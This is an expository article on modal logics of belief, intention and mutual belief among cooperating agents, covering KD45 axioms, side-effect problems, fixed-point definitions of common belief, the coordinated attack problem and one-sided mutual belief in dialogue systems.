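# Collective intention and mutual belief in modal logics of cooperating agents

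## What agents believe, want and intend in modal logic

Modal logics of cooperating agents are formal languages for stating when several agents, usually computer programs, act together rather than merely at the same time. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) illustrates the difference with drivers. In ordinary traffic, drivers act at the same time, and signs and the rules of the road coordinate them, but nobody would call this teamwork. Drivers who decide to travel somewhere as a convoy do act together, and the group seems to act as a single agent with its own beliefs, goals and intentions. An observer might see the same speeds and spacing in both cases, so the difference has to lie in what the drivers believe and intend. The logics therefore describe mental states as well as movements.

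A duet or a game of tennis needs more than one player, but an agent could pursue many other goals alone. Cohen and Levesque (1991), in *Teamwork*, ask why agents should form teams in those cases, given the overhead. They answer that team members can share the load in a way that survives certain failures and misunderstandings.

When the agents are programs, a definition of acting together has practical uses. In *A Tuning Machine for Cooperative Problem Solving*, Dunin-Kȩplicz and Verbrugge offer system designers their theory as a specification for building a correct system and a standard for verifying it. Wooldridge (1992) had already sought formalisms for specifying, "and perhaps ultimately verifying", systems of several intelligent agents. Levesque and his co-authors also wanted to be able to predict from their definition when team members have to communicate. On their account, even an "uh-huh"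 in conversation is an attempt to maintain the beliefs that a joint intention requires, and a team of robots would need some signal that serves the same purpose.

Mental terms have fairly modest meanings when applied to a program. For Dunin-Kȩplicz and Verbrugge, an agent's beliefs are the information it has about its environment, including other agents. Its desires are the states of affairs it would choose, and its intentions are the ones it has chosen to achieve.

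### Worlds and belief

The formal language begins with ordinary propositional logic, which has "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "if ... then" (→), and adds operators that tie a proposition to an agent. B_i φ means that agent i believes φ. Logicians give such formulas truth conditions by means of possible worlds, complete ways things might be, each of which settles every basic proposition as true or false. An accessibility relation connects the worlds. One can picture it as a set of arrows: a belief arrow of agent i runs from world w to world v if v is compatible with everything i believes in w. The worlds, the arrows and the assignment of truth values together form a Kripke model M. Writing M, w ⊨ φ for "φ is true at world w of model M", the condition for belief is:

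M, w ⊨ B_i φ if and only if M, v ⊨ φ for every world v that i's belief arrows reach from w.

*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) illustrates uncertainty with two worlds that an agent considers possible. The agent believes a formula that is true in both worlds, but not one that is true in only one of them. Adding a third world, the actual one, is enough to represent false beliefs too. Suppose driver a is leading driver b home. Let p stand for "the bridge is open" and q for "it is raining at the bridge".

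| World | p (bridge open) | q (rain) | a's belief arrows go to | b's belief arrows go to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 (actual) | false | true | w2, w3 | w1 |
| w2 | true | true | w2, w3 | w2 |
| w3 | true | false | w2, w3 | w3 |

At w1 the bridge is closed, but p holds in both worlds that driver a considers possible, w2 and w3, so B_a p is true and a is mistaken. Driver a has no opinion about the rain, since neither B_a q nor B_a ¬q holds. Driver b correctly believes that the bridge is closed. Applying the same rule twice gives beliefs about beliefs. In w2 and w3 driver b believes that the bridge is open, so at w1 driver a wrongly believes that b believes this. Driver b correctly believes that a is mistaken.

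Most theories of teamwork use a logic of belief called KD45, named after its four axioms, K, D, 4 and 5. Each axiom except K corresponds to a property of the arrows between possible worlds. The symbol ⊥ stands for a contradiction.

| Axiom | In words | Property of i's belief arrows |
|---|---|---|
| K: (B_i φ ∧ B_i(φ → ψ)) → B_i ψ | If i believes φ, and believes that φ implies ψ, then i believes ψ | None: K holds for any arrows |
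| D: ¬B_i ⊥ | i does not believe a contradiction | Serial: at least one arrow leaves every world |
| 4: B_i φ → B_i B_i φ | If i believes something, i believes that it believes it | Transitive: if arrows run from w to v and from v to u, one runs from w to u |
| 5: ¬B_i φ → B_i ¬B_i φ | If i does not believe something, i believes that it does not | Euclidean: if arrows run from w to v and from w to u, one runs from u to v |

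The system also includes the tautologies of propositional logic and two rules, modus ponens and belief generalization. Belief generalization allows B_i φ to be inferred from a proof of φ.

Axiom 5, for example, holds when the arrows are euclidean. Suppose i does not believe φ at w. Then some arrow leads from w to a world v where φ is false. Since the arrows are euclidean, every world u that i considers possible at w also has an arrow to v, so i does not believe φ at u either. Therefore i believes at w that it does not believe φ. Transitivity gives axiom 4 by a similar argument.

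KD45 leaves out the principle B_i φ → φ, under which everything an agent believes would be true. Logics of knowledge include it: in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic*, the corresponding formula expresses that an agent knows only truths. The principle would require an arrow from every world to itself, and driver a has none at w1. The omission is deliberate. Levesque and colleagues model agents whose beliefs are neither complete nor correct, because programs that act in a changing world have such beliefs. Rao and Georgeff consider adding the principle for agents they call competent, but remark that real agents would often find it hard to satisfy, since it covers beliefs about the future. Even without the principle, a KD45 agent believes each of its beliefs to be true, even the false ones, because the euclidean property gives every world the agent considers possible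 an arrow to itself.

### Goals and intentions

The philosopher Michael Bratman supplied the idea that an agent needs intentions as well as beliefs and desires. His *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* treats intentions as elements of partial plans. People have limited time to think, so they settle some questions in advance and reason from there. In a later summary in *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman writes that such plans pose problems of means and filter the possible solutions.

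In *BDI Logics*, a handbook chapter on belief-desire-intention models, Meyer, Broersen and Herzig (2015) give the example of a speaker who intends to lecture in Amsterdam tomorrow. Once the speaker also intends to go by car, there is no reason to study train timetables. A desire may influence what an agent does, but an intention controls it and resists reconsideration. An agent gives up an intention after achieving it, coming to believe it impossible, or abandoning a larger intention that it served.

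Logicians represent goals and intentions with further operators, each with its own accessibility relation. Goal_i φ means that φ is true in every world compatible with agent i's goals, and I_i φ, "i intends to bring about φ", means that φ is true in every world compatible with i's intentions. Dunin-Kȩplicz and Verbrugge give both operators axiom K and the generalization rule, and then add the following.

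| Axiom | In words | Property of the arrows |
|---|---|---|
| ¬I_i ⊥ | i's intentions do not conflict | At least one intention arrow leaves every world |
| I_i φ → Goal_i φ | Whatever i intends is one of its goals | Every goal arrow is also an intention arrow |
| I_i φ → B_i I_i φ | i is aware of the intentions it has | If a belief arrow runs from w to v and an intention arrow from v to u, an intention arrow runs from w to u |
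| ¬I_i φ → B_i ¬I_i φ | i is aware of the intentions it lacks | If an intention arrow runs from w to v and a belief arrow from w to u, an intention arrow runs from u to v |

Two more axioms make the agent aware, in the same way, of the goals it has and those it lacks. Rao and Georgeff assume only that the agent is aware of the goals and intentions it has.

In the second row, the intention arrows include the goal arrows because intentions are a selection from goals. An agent intends φ only if φ holds in every world its intention arrows reach, so adding arrows can only reduce what it intends. Together, the two awareness properties mean that in every world the agent considers possible, it has exactly the intentions it actually has.

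No axiom forbids conflicting goals, because an agent may start with many objectives and only later choose among them. However, Goal_i p and Goal_i ¬p can both be true at a world only if no goal arrow leaves it, since no world makes p both true and false. The agent then has every proposition as a goal, because a goal only has to be true at every world the arrows reach, and there are no such worlds. Dunin-Kȩplicz and Verbrugge note that they could choose other axioms here without changing the rest of their definitions. Rao and Georgeff use a logic in which desires may conflict but goals may not, and the agent must believe that it can achieve each goal.

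These axioms capture rather little of Bratman's theory. They describe an agent at a single moment, so an agent that intended something at noon and dropped it a second later for no reason would satisfy all of them. A logic must represent time to express that intentions persist. Cohen and Levesque include persistence in the definition of intention by defining it in terms of goals that an agent keeps until it believes them achieved or out of reach. Meyer and colleagues find this reduction surprising, given how strongly Bratman had argued that intentions do not reduce to other attitudes. Rao and Georgeff take intention as basic, like Dunin-Kȩplicz and Verbrugge, and treat persistence as a matter of strategy. Their blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also drops an intention when it no longer believes success is an option, and an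 open-minded agent also does so when the intended thing is no longer among its goals.

### Believing and intending the consequences

All operators of this kind share a weakness called logical omniscience. If ψ follows logically from φ, then ψ is true in every world where φ is true, so an agent that believes φ also believes ψ. A program that believed the axioms of arithmetic would believe every theorem, however long the proof. The same reasoning applies to intentions, where the results are even odder. A driver who intends to get home also intends to either get home or end up in a ditch, and every agent intends every tautology.

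A logic that turned every foreseen side effect into a goal would misdescribe some people. In the usual example, given in the survey text *Pro-attitudes* (1994), a person may have the goal of going to the dentist, with pain as a necessary consequence, without having the goal of suffering pain.

Whether a logic makes the patient intend the pain depends on how the filling and the pain are connected. The patient believes that fillings hurt, but this is not a law of logic. Rao and Georgeff use this difference by letting the intention arrows reach worlds that the belief arrows do not. Suppose there are two worlds, u and v. The patient gets a filling this afternoon in both, but feels pain only in u. From either world, the belief arrows lead only to u, while the goal and intention arrows lead to both u and v. The patient then believes that the filling will bring pain and intends the filling, but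 does not intend the pain, because the intention arrows also lead to v, where there is no pain. This model satisfies all the axioms in the tables above, so the logic of Dunin-Kȩplicz and Verbrugge also allows the patient to intend the filling without intending the pain.

Side effects are harder to keep out of an agent's intentions when goals are tied more closely to beliefs. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, set out to show how agents can intend something without intending all its foreseen side effects. In their logic, however, every world compatible with the agent's goals must also be compatible with its beliefs, so a patient who believes that a filling will cause pain cannot have goals compatible with a painless filling. Rao and Georgeff object that the patient then avoids intending the pain only if, at some future time, the patient stops believing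 that the filling causes it. In their companion paper, *Asymmetry Thesis and Side-Effect Problems in Linear-Time and Branching-Time Intention Logics*, they acknowledge that their own logic solves all the side-effect problems but models only a weak form of another of Bratman's principles, the asymmetry thesis. This thesis holds that it is irrational to intend something while believing one will not do it, but not irrational to intend it without believing that one will.

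None of this affects consequences that are strictly logical, or those that follow from an implication the agent itself intends. Rao and Georgeff mention a partial remedy, giving up axiom K and the generalization rule in favour of a weaker semantics, but decline it to keep a standard logic. Meyer and colleagues describe a similar repair for preferences, but under it an agent that prefers "φ and ψ" need no longer prefer φ, which seems a lot to give up. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, corrected several other faults in Cohen and Levesque's theory, but report that their version still has the full omniscience problem and part of the side-effect problem. Dunin-Kȩplicz and Verbrugge also accept omniscience and postpone the repair, so their formulas describe an ideal reasoner. Anyone who checks a real program against these formulas has to decide which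 consequences the program must draw.

### From "I intend" to "we intend"

The operators introduced so far are not enough to distinguish a convoy from ordinary traffic. Two strangers driving to the same stadium are not driving there together, even if both intend that the cars keep moving (so that I_a φ and I_b φ are both true) and each has correct beliefs about where the other is heading.

Philosophers disagree about whether individual attitudes can add up to a collective intention. According to *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (2020), Bratman reduces collective intention to individual intentions, beliefs and common belief, while Margaret Gilbert, whose model case is two people walking together, and John Searle hold that no such reduction is possible. The logicians side with Bratman in practice. Levesque and colleagues write that joint intentions ultimately reduce to the mental states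 of the participants. The 2020 paper describes Dunin-Kȩplicz and Verbrugge as different because they treat both individual and collective intentions as "first-class citizens", but they themselves say that collective intention is not a primitive operator in their logic, and they define it from individual intentions and beliefs. If they are right that this can be done, the drivers in the convoy must have some further beliefs and intentions, presumably about the other drivers' beliefs and intentions, that the drivers in ordinary traffic lack.

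## How mutual belief is built from individual belief

In the simplest sense, a group believes whatever all its members believe. Logicians call this general belief and write it E_G φ. For a group G with members 1 to n, it is just a conjunction of individual beliefs:

E_G φ ↔ B_1 φ ∧ B_2 φ ∧ ... ∧ B_n φ

Applying the operator twice gives E_G E_G φ, or E_G^2 φ for short, which means that every member believes that every member believes φ. In general, E_G^1 φ is E_G φ, and E_G^{k+1} φ is E_G E_G^k φ.

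General belief is too weak for a convoy. Suppose both drivers have heard on the radio that the bridge ahead is closed, but driver 1 thinks driver 2's radio is off. In the following model, p stands for "the bridge is closed" and u is the actual world. The arrows satisfy the KD45 conditions.

| World | p (bridge closed) | 1's belief arrows go to | 2's belief arrows go to |
|---|---|---|---|
| u (actual) | true | v | u |
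| v | true | v | w |
| w | false | w | w |

At u, driver 1's arrow leads to v and driver 2's arrow leads back to u. Since p is true at both worlds, both drivers believe p, so E_G p is true at u. But driver 2's arrow from v leads to w, where the bridge is open, so driver 2 does not believe p at v. Since v is the only world driver 1 considers possible at u, driver 1 does not believe that driver 2 believes p. Driver 1 may head for the bridge to keep the convoy together, although neither driver thinks it is open.

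Requiring E_G^2 p would close this gap but leave another at a higher level. If we lengthen the row of worlds, alternate the two drivers' arrows along it, and make p false only at the world k + 1 arrows from u, then E_G^k p is true at u but E_G^{k+1} p is false there. Mutual belief, C_G φ, closes the gap at every level.

### Three definitions of mutual belief

The most direct definition is an infinite conjunction:

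C_G φ = E_G φ ∧ E_G^2 φ ∧ E_G^3 φ ∧ ...

This conveys the idea, but formulas of ordinary modal logic are finite, so the language itself has no room for it. A definition in terms of possible worlds avoids the problem:

M, w ⊨ C_G φ if and only if M, v ⊨ φ for every world v reachable from w through one or more arrows, each belonging to some member of G.

The two definitions agree because each level of general belief corresponds to one length of chain. E_G φ is true at a world if φ is true at every world one arrow away. Each additional E_G lengthens the chains by one arrow, so E_G^k φ is true at a world if φ is true at the end of every chain of k arrows from it. All the levels together therefore cover all the chains. In the bridge model, driver 1's arrow from u to v and driver 2's arrow from v to w form a chain that ends where p is false, so the drivers do not mutually believe p at u.

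Dunin-Kȩplicz and Verbrugge use a third definition, which consists of an axiom and a rule of inference:

- Fixed-point axiom: C_G φ → E_G(φ ∧ C_G φ)
- Induction rule: from χ → E_G(φ ∧ χ), infer χ → C_G φ

The axiom looks circular because C_G appears on both sides. To see what it requires, one can replace C_G φ with an unknown proposition X and look for solutions of X ↔ E_G(φ ∧ X). Mutual belief, defined by chains, is one solution. Every chain is either a single arrow or an arrow followed by another chain, so φ is true at the end of every chain from w exactly when, at each world one arrow from w, φ is true and is also true at the end of every chain from there. A contradiction is also a solution, because KD45 agents never believe contradictions, so both sides are false at every world. The axiom alone therefore allows C_G φ to be false at every world, however much the agents agree.

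The induction rule excludes this. Suppose χ → E_G(φ ∧ χ) is true at every world, and χ is true at w. Then φ and χ are both true at every world one arrow from w. Since χ is true there, both are also true two arrows away, and so on. So φ is true at the end of every chain. The rule therefore makes C_G φ the weakest solution, the one that follows from all the others. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) call this solution the greatest fixed point.

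The converse of the axiom can also be derived from the rule. Let χ be E_G(φ ∧ C_G φ). C_G φ implies χ by the axiom, so χ implies E_G(φ ∧ χ). It then follows from the rule that χ implies C_G φ.

The rule explains how agents can reach mutual belief without acquiring infinitely many beliefs one at a time. Let χ be "the dispatcher has announced the closure on a channel that every driver hears". If, whenever χ is true, every driver believes both χ and that the bridge is closed, then the announcement produces mutual belief in the closure in one step. This condition must hold at every world in the model, including worlds that a driver merely considers possible. The drivers must therefore already take for granted that they can all hear the channel.

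The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the history of these definitions. David Lewis published the first full philosophical analysis in *Convention* (1969). His conditions, which resemble the induction rule, require a state of affairs that gives everyone reason to believe that it holds, that everyone has reason to believe that it holds, and that the proposition in question is true. Lewis called the result common knowledge, but later found the term "unfortunate", since nothing guarantees that the proposition is true. Stephen Schiffer (1972) used the infinite hierarchy of "i knows that j knows that ...". The economist Robert Aumann (1976) gave a definition that amounts to truth in every reachable world. Gilbert Harman (1977) proposed the circular definition, which Jon Barwise later made precise as a greatest fixed point. In the encyclopedia, "mutual knowledge"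 means only that everyone knows the proposition, the counterpart of E_G.

The fixed-point and infinite-conjunction definitions do not agree for every group attitude built this way. Halpern and Moses also consider groups whose members each come to know φ at some time, though not necessarily the same time. In this case the fixed point is stronger than the infinite conjunction, because infinitely many facts may each hold eventually without ever all holding at once.

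### Being wrong about what the group believes

Aumann's agents have knowledge, and each agent's information divides the worlds into cells. The agent cannot tell apart the worlds within a cell, so the arrows between them run both ways and any chain of arrows can be retraced. Belief arrows may run only one way, so mutual belief behaves differently from common knowledge.

Suppose driver 1 sends driver 2 a message about a change of route, wrongly trusting the network to deliver it. Let p stand for "driver 2 has received the message".

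| World | p (message received) | 1's belief arrows go to | 2's belief arrows go to |
|---|---|---|---|
| u (actual): sent but lost | false | v | w |
| v: sent and received | true | v | v |
| w: never sent | false | w | w |

At v every arrow leads back to v, so p is mutually believed there. Driver 1 considers only v possible at u, so B_1 C_G p is true at u. But C_G p is false at u, because driver 2's arrow from u leads to w, where p is false. Some theories of teamwork call driver 1's belief a one-sided mutual belief. Driver 2 has a one-sided mutual belief in not-p, because at w both drivers believe that no message has arrived, both believe that they both believe it, and so on.

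The model also shows that mutual belief lacks negative introspection, the counterpart of KD45's axiom 5:

¬C_G φ → C_G ¬C_G φ

At u the drivers do not mutually believe p. They also do not mutually believe that this mutual belief is missing, because C_G p is true at v, which they can reach. Driver 1 does not even individually believe that it is missing. Dunin-Kȩplicz and Verbrugge accept that, in their theory, agents are generally unaware of the absence of a collective belief.

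Adding negative introspection for mutual belief as an axiom would be a strong assumption. Bonanno and Nehring (1999), in *Common Belief with the Logic of Individual Belief*, prove that it is equivalent to B_i C_G φ → C_G φ, which means no agent is ever wrong in thinking that the group mutually believes something.

If negative introspection holds for mutual belief and C_G φ is false, then the group mutually believes that C_G φ is false. Each member therefore believes that it is false and, being consistent, does not believe C_G φ. Conversely, if members never believe C_G φ when it is false, then whenever it is false, no member believes it. By axiom 5 for individual belief, each member believes that they do not believe C_G φ. Each also believes that they would believe C_G φ if it were true, so each concludes that it is false. Everyone therefore believes ¬C_G φ whenever it is true, and by the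 induction rule, this belief is mutual.

Adding the axiom rules out the possibility that a message is lost, so it seems better to omit the axiom for agents that communicate over real networks.

### The laws of mutual belief

Axioms D and 4 do carry over from individual to mutual belief. At least one chain leaves every world, which gives D, and two chains joined end to end make another chain, which gives 4. One might therefore expect mutual belief among KD45 agents to have the logic KD4. But the following formula, in which C stands for mutual belief in the whole group, is also true in every KD45 model, and KD4 does not prove it:

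C(Cφ → φ)

The reason is the same as for a single KD45 agent, namely that every world an agent considers possible has an arrow to itself. Every world at the end of a chain can therefore reach itself, so if Cφ is true there, φ is true there too. The group thus mutually believes that its mutual beliefs are true, even though they may be false.

The logician Andreas Herzig conjectured that KD4 with this axiom was the whole logic of mutual belief, and reportedly considered the question "the most important open problem in epistemic logic". In *Common Belief Revisited*, Ågotnes (2025) disproves the conjecture by showing that the logic needs a further axiom, which depends on the number of agents.

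To state the axiom, let Ĉφ abbreviate ¬C¬φ, which means that φ is true at some world the group can reach. For two agents the axiom is:

(Ĉφ₁ ∧ Ĉφ₂ ∧ Ĉφ₃) → Ĉ((Ĉφ₁ ∧ Ĉφ₂) ∨ (Ĉφ₁ ∧ Ĉφ₃) ∨ (Ĉφ₂ ∧ Ĉφ₃))

In words, if the group can reach a φ₁-world, a φ₂-world and a φ₃-world, it can reach a single world from which at least two of the three propositions are still reachable.

The proof uses the pigeonhole principle. Suppose three chains lead from a world s to worlds t₁, t₂ and t₃, where φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃ are true respectively. Each chain starts with an arrow of agent 1 or agent 2, so at least two of the three start with the same agent's arrow. Say these are the chains to t₁ and t₂, and the agent is agent 1. Let x and y be the worlds where their first arrows end. Because agent 1's arrows are euclidean, agent 1 has arrows from x to y and from x to itself.

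The group's arrows lead from x to t₁ along the rest of the original chain, or along the arrow from x to itself if x is t₁. They also lead from x to y and, if y is not t₂, from there to t₂. So Ĉφ₁ and Ĉφ₂ are both true at x, which is one arrow from s. The other cases differ only in their labels.

With three agents the formula can fail. Suppose three drivers each believe the convoy has mutually agreed on a meeting place, but driver 1 thinks it is the bridge, driver 2 the station and driver 3 the stadium. The actual world then has one arrow for each driver, leading to three different worlds, and every arrow from each of those worlds leads back to that same world. Each meeting place is the agreed one at some reachable world, but no reachable world has arrows to worlds with different agreed meeting places.

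This example also answers Herzig's question. KD4 and C(Cφ → φ) are sound for any number of agents, so everything derivable from them is true in the three-driver model. The two-agent axiom is false in that model, so it cannot be derived from them, even though it is true whenever there are only two agents.

For n agents, the general axiom concerns n + 1 propositions instead of three. Ågotnes proves that, for every n of at least two, adding it to KD4 and C(Cφ → φ) gives a complete logic of mutual belief. The proof takes any formula consistent with the axioms and builds a KD45 model where it is true. The starting world needs to reach only finitely many other worlds for the formula to be true. If there are more than n of these, the new axiom provides a world that reaches two of them and can replace both. Repeating this leaves at most n, so each can have a different agent's arrow from the starting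 world. The worlds further along all reach themselves, so the proof can copy them and assign arrows to alternating agents without breaking the KD45 conditions.

If the number of agents is not fixed in advance, the counting axiom disappears and Herzig's conjecture is correct. These results concern a language whose only modal operator is C. The system of Dunin-Kȩplicz and Verbrugge, which also has operators for individual belief, was already complete, so their theory of teamwork does not need to change. The results do show that it is wrong to treat a group as one more believer with a slightly weaker logic.

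### Coordinated attack

Mutual belief may be easy to define, but its counterpart for knowledge, common knowledge, is hard to produce by sending messages. The classic illustration is the coordinated attack problem, introduced by Jim Gray in 1978. Two army divisions are on opposite hills, with the enemy in the valley between them. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals have no prior plan and can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. Neither general will attack without being sure that the other will too.

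General A sends General B the message "Let's attack at dawn", and it arrives. B now knows the proposal, but A does not know that B knows, so B sends a confirmation. When the confirmation arrives, A knows that B knows, but B does not know that A knows this. A could confirm the confirmation, but each delivery adds at most one level of knowledge.

Halpern and Moses prove that no number of delivered messages is enough for the generals to attack together. Without any messages, the generals do not attack. Suppose that k deliveries are not enough but k + 1 are. The general who sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it has arrived, and so would also attack if it were lost. Since the protocol guarantees that neither general attacks alone, the other would then have to attack too. So k deliveries would be enough, which contradicts the assumption.

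A guaranteed joint attack requires common knowledge. Let ψ be "both generals are attacking". A general decides whether to attack using the information available to him, so if he attacks, he also attacks in every situation he cannot distinguish from the actual one. If the protocol is correct, the other general attacks in all those situations as well. Each general therefore knows ψ whenever it is true, and by the induction rule ψ is then common knowledge. But Halpern and Moses also show that, when message delivery is not guaranteed, nothing becomes common knowledge that would not have become so without any messages. Generals with a correct protocol therefore never attack.

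Guaranteed delivery does not produce common knowledge if the delivery time is uncertain. Suppose every message arrives either at once or after exactly ε seconds. The sender has to wait ε seconds to be sure that the message has arrived. The recipient cannot tell whether it was delayed, so they have to allow that the sender may still be waiting. Each further level of "the sender knows that the recipient knows" takes another ε seconds, so the two never reach common knowledge. If they share a clock and the message states when it was sent, both can treat its delivery as common knowledge ε seconds after that time. Some theories of teamwork use similar time-stamped attitudes in place of ordinary mutual belief.

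These impossibility results depend on the principle that whatever is known is true. If one general knows that the plan is common knowledge, then it is common knowledge, so the plan cannot be common knowledge in one situation but not in another where that general has the same information. This argument does not apply to mutual belief, because beliefs can be false. Suppose both generals wrongly believe that the messenger always gets through immediately, and each believes that the other believes this, and so on. A will then believe that the plan is mutually believed as soon as the messenger leaves, and B will believe it when the messenger arrives.

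If the messenger does arrive, they are right. In KD45, a group mutually believes φ whenever every member believes that it does:

E_G C_G φ → C_G φ

If the left-hand side holds, φ is true at the end of every chain of two or more arrows. That includes the worlds one arrow away, because whenever an agent has an arrow into a world, the agent also has an arrow from that world to itself. A single message over an unreliable channel can therefore create mutual belief in the plan, even though no number of messages could create common knowledge of it. But if the enemy captures the messenger, the generals are in the same position as the drivers whose message was lost. A believes that the plan is mutually believed, and attacks alone.

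Halpern and Moses describe computers that behave "eagerly", treating a message as common knowledge as soon as they send or receive it. If every message arrives within ε seconds, any false belief lasts at most that long. They compare this with distributed databases, whose sites record a transaction at slightly different times and have inconsistent records in the interval. Eager behaviour is reasonable if nothing the computers later observe could show that the belief was false, or if a short inconsistency does little harm, but neither condition holds for an attack that depends on one messenger.

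### Levels between general and mutual belief

Generals with different priorities could act on less than common knowledge. In Parikh's *Levels of Knowledge, Games, and Group Action*, both generals would most like to attack together, but would rather have B attack alone than do nothing, perhaps because B's army is small enough to risk. A can then send a message ordering B to attack on receiving it and to send an acknowledgement, which A will not acknowledge. A attacks only if B's acknowledgement arrives, so A never attacks alone, though B may.

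For some purposes, one particular level of nested knowledge is enough. In Parikh's example, Bob wants Ann to collect the children at four and e-mails her at two, knowing that she always reads her e-mail at three. Bob then knows that Ann will know, which is all he needs. A telephone call would create common knowledge, which would be harmless here. But if Bob wants Ann to know about his seminar without feeling obliged to attend, a higher level would be harmful. He wants to know that she knows, but does not want her to know that he knows this. He might therefore have a student mention the seminar to her without saying who sent the message.

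The muddy children puzzle shows that each additional level can matter. Some children have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the others' foreheads but not their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether any of them can prove that they are muddy. If k children are muddy, those children all answer yes the k-th time he asks. When k is two, every child could already see a muddy forehead, so everyone knew what the father was about to say. But neither muddy child knew that the other knew it. Halpern and Moses show that k muddy children need k levels of "everyone knows" to work out the answer, and have only k − 1 before the father speaks. Telling each child privately would not have helped. When Parikh tried the puzzle on his daughter's seventh-grade class, the children could not get beyond the first one or two levels.

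Parikh introduced a general theory of such levels in 1986 and developed it with Paul Krasucki. They define the level of a fact as the set of all strings of knowledge operators, such as "1 knows that 2 knows that 1 knows", that are true of it. Because whatever is known is true, deleting any operator from a true string leaves a true string. For instance, if agent 1 knows that agent 2 knows p, then both know p. A level is therefore determined by the smallest strings missing from it, which are those that become strings in the level when any one operator is deleted. For a finite group, a theorem of Graham Higman implies that each level has only finitely many of these, so there are only countably many possible levels, although there are uncountably many sets of strings. Klein and Pacuit credit this result to Parikh and Krasucki in *Levels of Knowledge and Belief*.

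The argument does not work for belief. In the lost-message model, driver 1 believes that driver 2 believes p, but driver 2 does not believe p, so deleting the first operator turns a true string into a false one. Dunin-Kȩplicz and Verbrugge note that the levels of belief have a different structure for this reason. In KD45, each level of the simpler sequence E_G φ, E_G^2 φ, E_G^3 φ and so on still implies the one before, because any world k arrows away is also k + 1 arrows away. The last agent in the chain has an arrow from that world to itself.

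Dunin-Kȩplicz and Verbrugge describe collective belief as hard to achieve but easy to understand. General belief requires much less of the communication medium, because each agent only has to receive the information somehow, but the agents then have to keep track of what the others believe about it. If a team mutually believes that the bridge is closed and the only other route goes through the tunnel, each driver can count on the others to conclude that they should take the tunnel, and to expect everyone else to conclude this too. With general belief alone, every driver still reaches the conclusion but cannot assume that the others have.

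Dunin-Kȩplicz (2011), in the presentation *Calibrating Expressiveness of Collective Notions*, applies this trade-off to a hypothetical team of robots supervised by unmanned aircraft. Robots that act individually need only general belief about the group's intentions, while those that work in pairs need a second level, E_G^2, to reason about each other's beliefs and intentions. Dunin-Kȩplicz also states that teamwork requires mutual belief, yet none of these robots has to reach it. The lower levels are a compromise that requires less communication and reasoning, and a designer who adopts them has to check that two levels are enough for the task.

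## Mutual belief as one agent sees it

In the lost-message case, driver 1 believed that both drivers mutually believed the message had arrived. Driver 1 could not have discovered the mistake by checking its own beliefs. A program, too, can consult only its own beliefs, so designers of dialogue systems (programs that converse with people) have defined mutual belief from a single agent's point of view.

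Saget and Guyomard (2008), in *Goal-oriented Dialog as a Collaborative Subordinated Activity involving Collective Acceptance*, write MB_{i,j} φ for "i and j share the belief φ, from i's point of view". They define it by a recursion in which the two agents change places:

MB_{i,j} φ ↔ B_i(φ ∧ MB_{j,i} φ)

In *Speech Acts and Rationality*, Cohen and Levesque had already used the same recursion in a theory that derives the conditions for making a request from general principles about beliefs, goals and actions.

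Believing a conjunction is the same as believing both its parts, so one can unfold the definition level by level:

- MB_{i,j} φ ↔ B_i φ ∧ B_i MB_{j,i} φ
- ↔ B_i φ ∧ B_i B_j φ ∧ B_i B_j MB_{i,j} φ
- ↔ B_i φ ∧ B_i B_j φ ∧ B_i B_j B_i φ ∧ B_i B_j B_i MB_{j,i} φ
- ↔ B_i φ ∧ B_i B_j φ ∧ B_i B_j B_i φ ∧ B_i B_j B_i B_j φ ∧ B_i B_j B_i B_j MB_{i,j} φ

Every conjunct begins with B_i, so the formula describes only i's beliefs, including those about j, and not what j actually believes.

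However far one unfolds it, a term containing MB remains at the end, so the recursion alone does not fix what MB means. Like the fixed-point axiom for C_G, it also holds if the operator is never true, and an induction rule again excludes this. Since the recursion links two operators, the rule has two premises:

From χ → B_i(φ ∧ ξ) and ξ → B_j(φ ∧ χ), infer χ → MB_{i,j} φ.

The rule makes MB_{i,j} φ the weakest solution of the recursion, which is true whenever all the levels above are true. Saget and Guyomard give only the recursion, so anyone proving things about their operator has to add the rule.

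### From one side to both

With this rule and KD45 beliefs, one can express one-sided mutual belief in terms of ordinary mutual belief, and the other way round:

- MB_{i,j} φ ↔ B_i C_{i,j} φ
- C_{i,j} φ ↔ MB_{i,j} φ ∧ MB_{j,i} φ

The proof starts by showing that B_i C_{i,j} φ implies MB_{i,j} φ. By the fixed-point axiom, C_{i,j} φ implies both B_i φ and B_j C_{i,j} φ. So if i believes C_{i,j} φ, then i believes both B_i φ and B_j C_{i,j} φ. A KD45 agent that believes it believes φ also believes φ, because every world it considers possible has an arrow to itself. This gives B_i C_{i,j} φ → B_i(φ ∧ B_j C_{i,j} φ), and the same argument works with i and j exchanged. These two implications are the premises of the new rule, with B_i C_{i,j} φ as χ and B_j C_{i,j} φ as ξ, so the rule gives B_i C_{i,j} φ → MB_{i,j} φ.

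Let χ be the conjunction MB_{i,j} φ ∧ MB_{j,i} φ. If MB_{i,j} φ is true, then by the recursion i believes both φ and MB_{j,i} φ. By axiom 4, i also believes MB_{i,j} φ, since that is one of i's beliefs. Hence MB_{i,j} φ → B_i(φ ∧ χ), and likewise MB_{j,i} φ → B_j(φ ∧ χ). Together these give χ → E_G(φ ∧ χ), where G is the group of i and j, and the induction rule for mutual belief then gives χ → C_{i,j} φ.

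Only two implications remain. If MB_{i,j} φ is true, then i believes χ and therefore believes C_{i,j} φ. If C_{i,j} φ is true, then both agents believe it, and each agent's belief implies the corresponding one-sided mutual belief.

Miller, Pfau and colleagues (2017), in *Logics of Common Ground*, call B_i C_G φ a presupposition of agent i. They take the idea from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who held that speakers presuppose whatever they believe to be common ground. Stalnaker also held that a group has a common belief exactly when each member believes that it does. For two agents, this is the second equivalence above.

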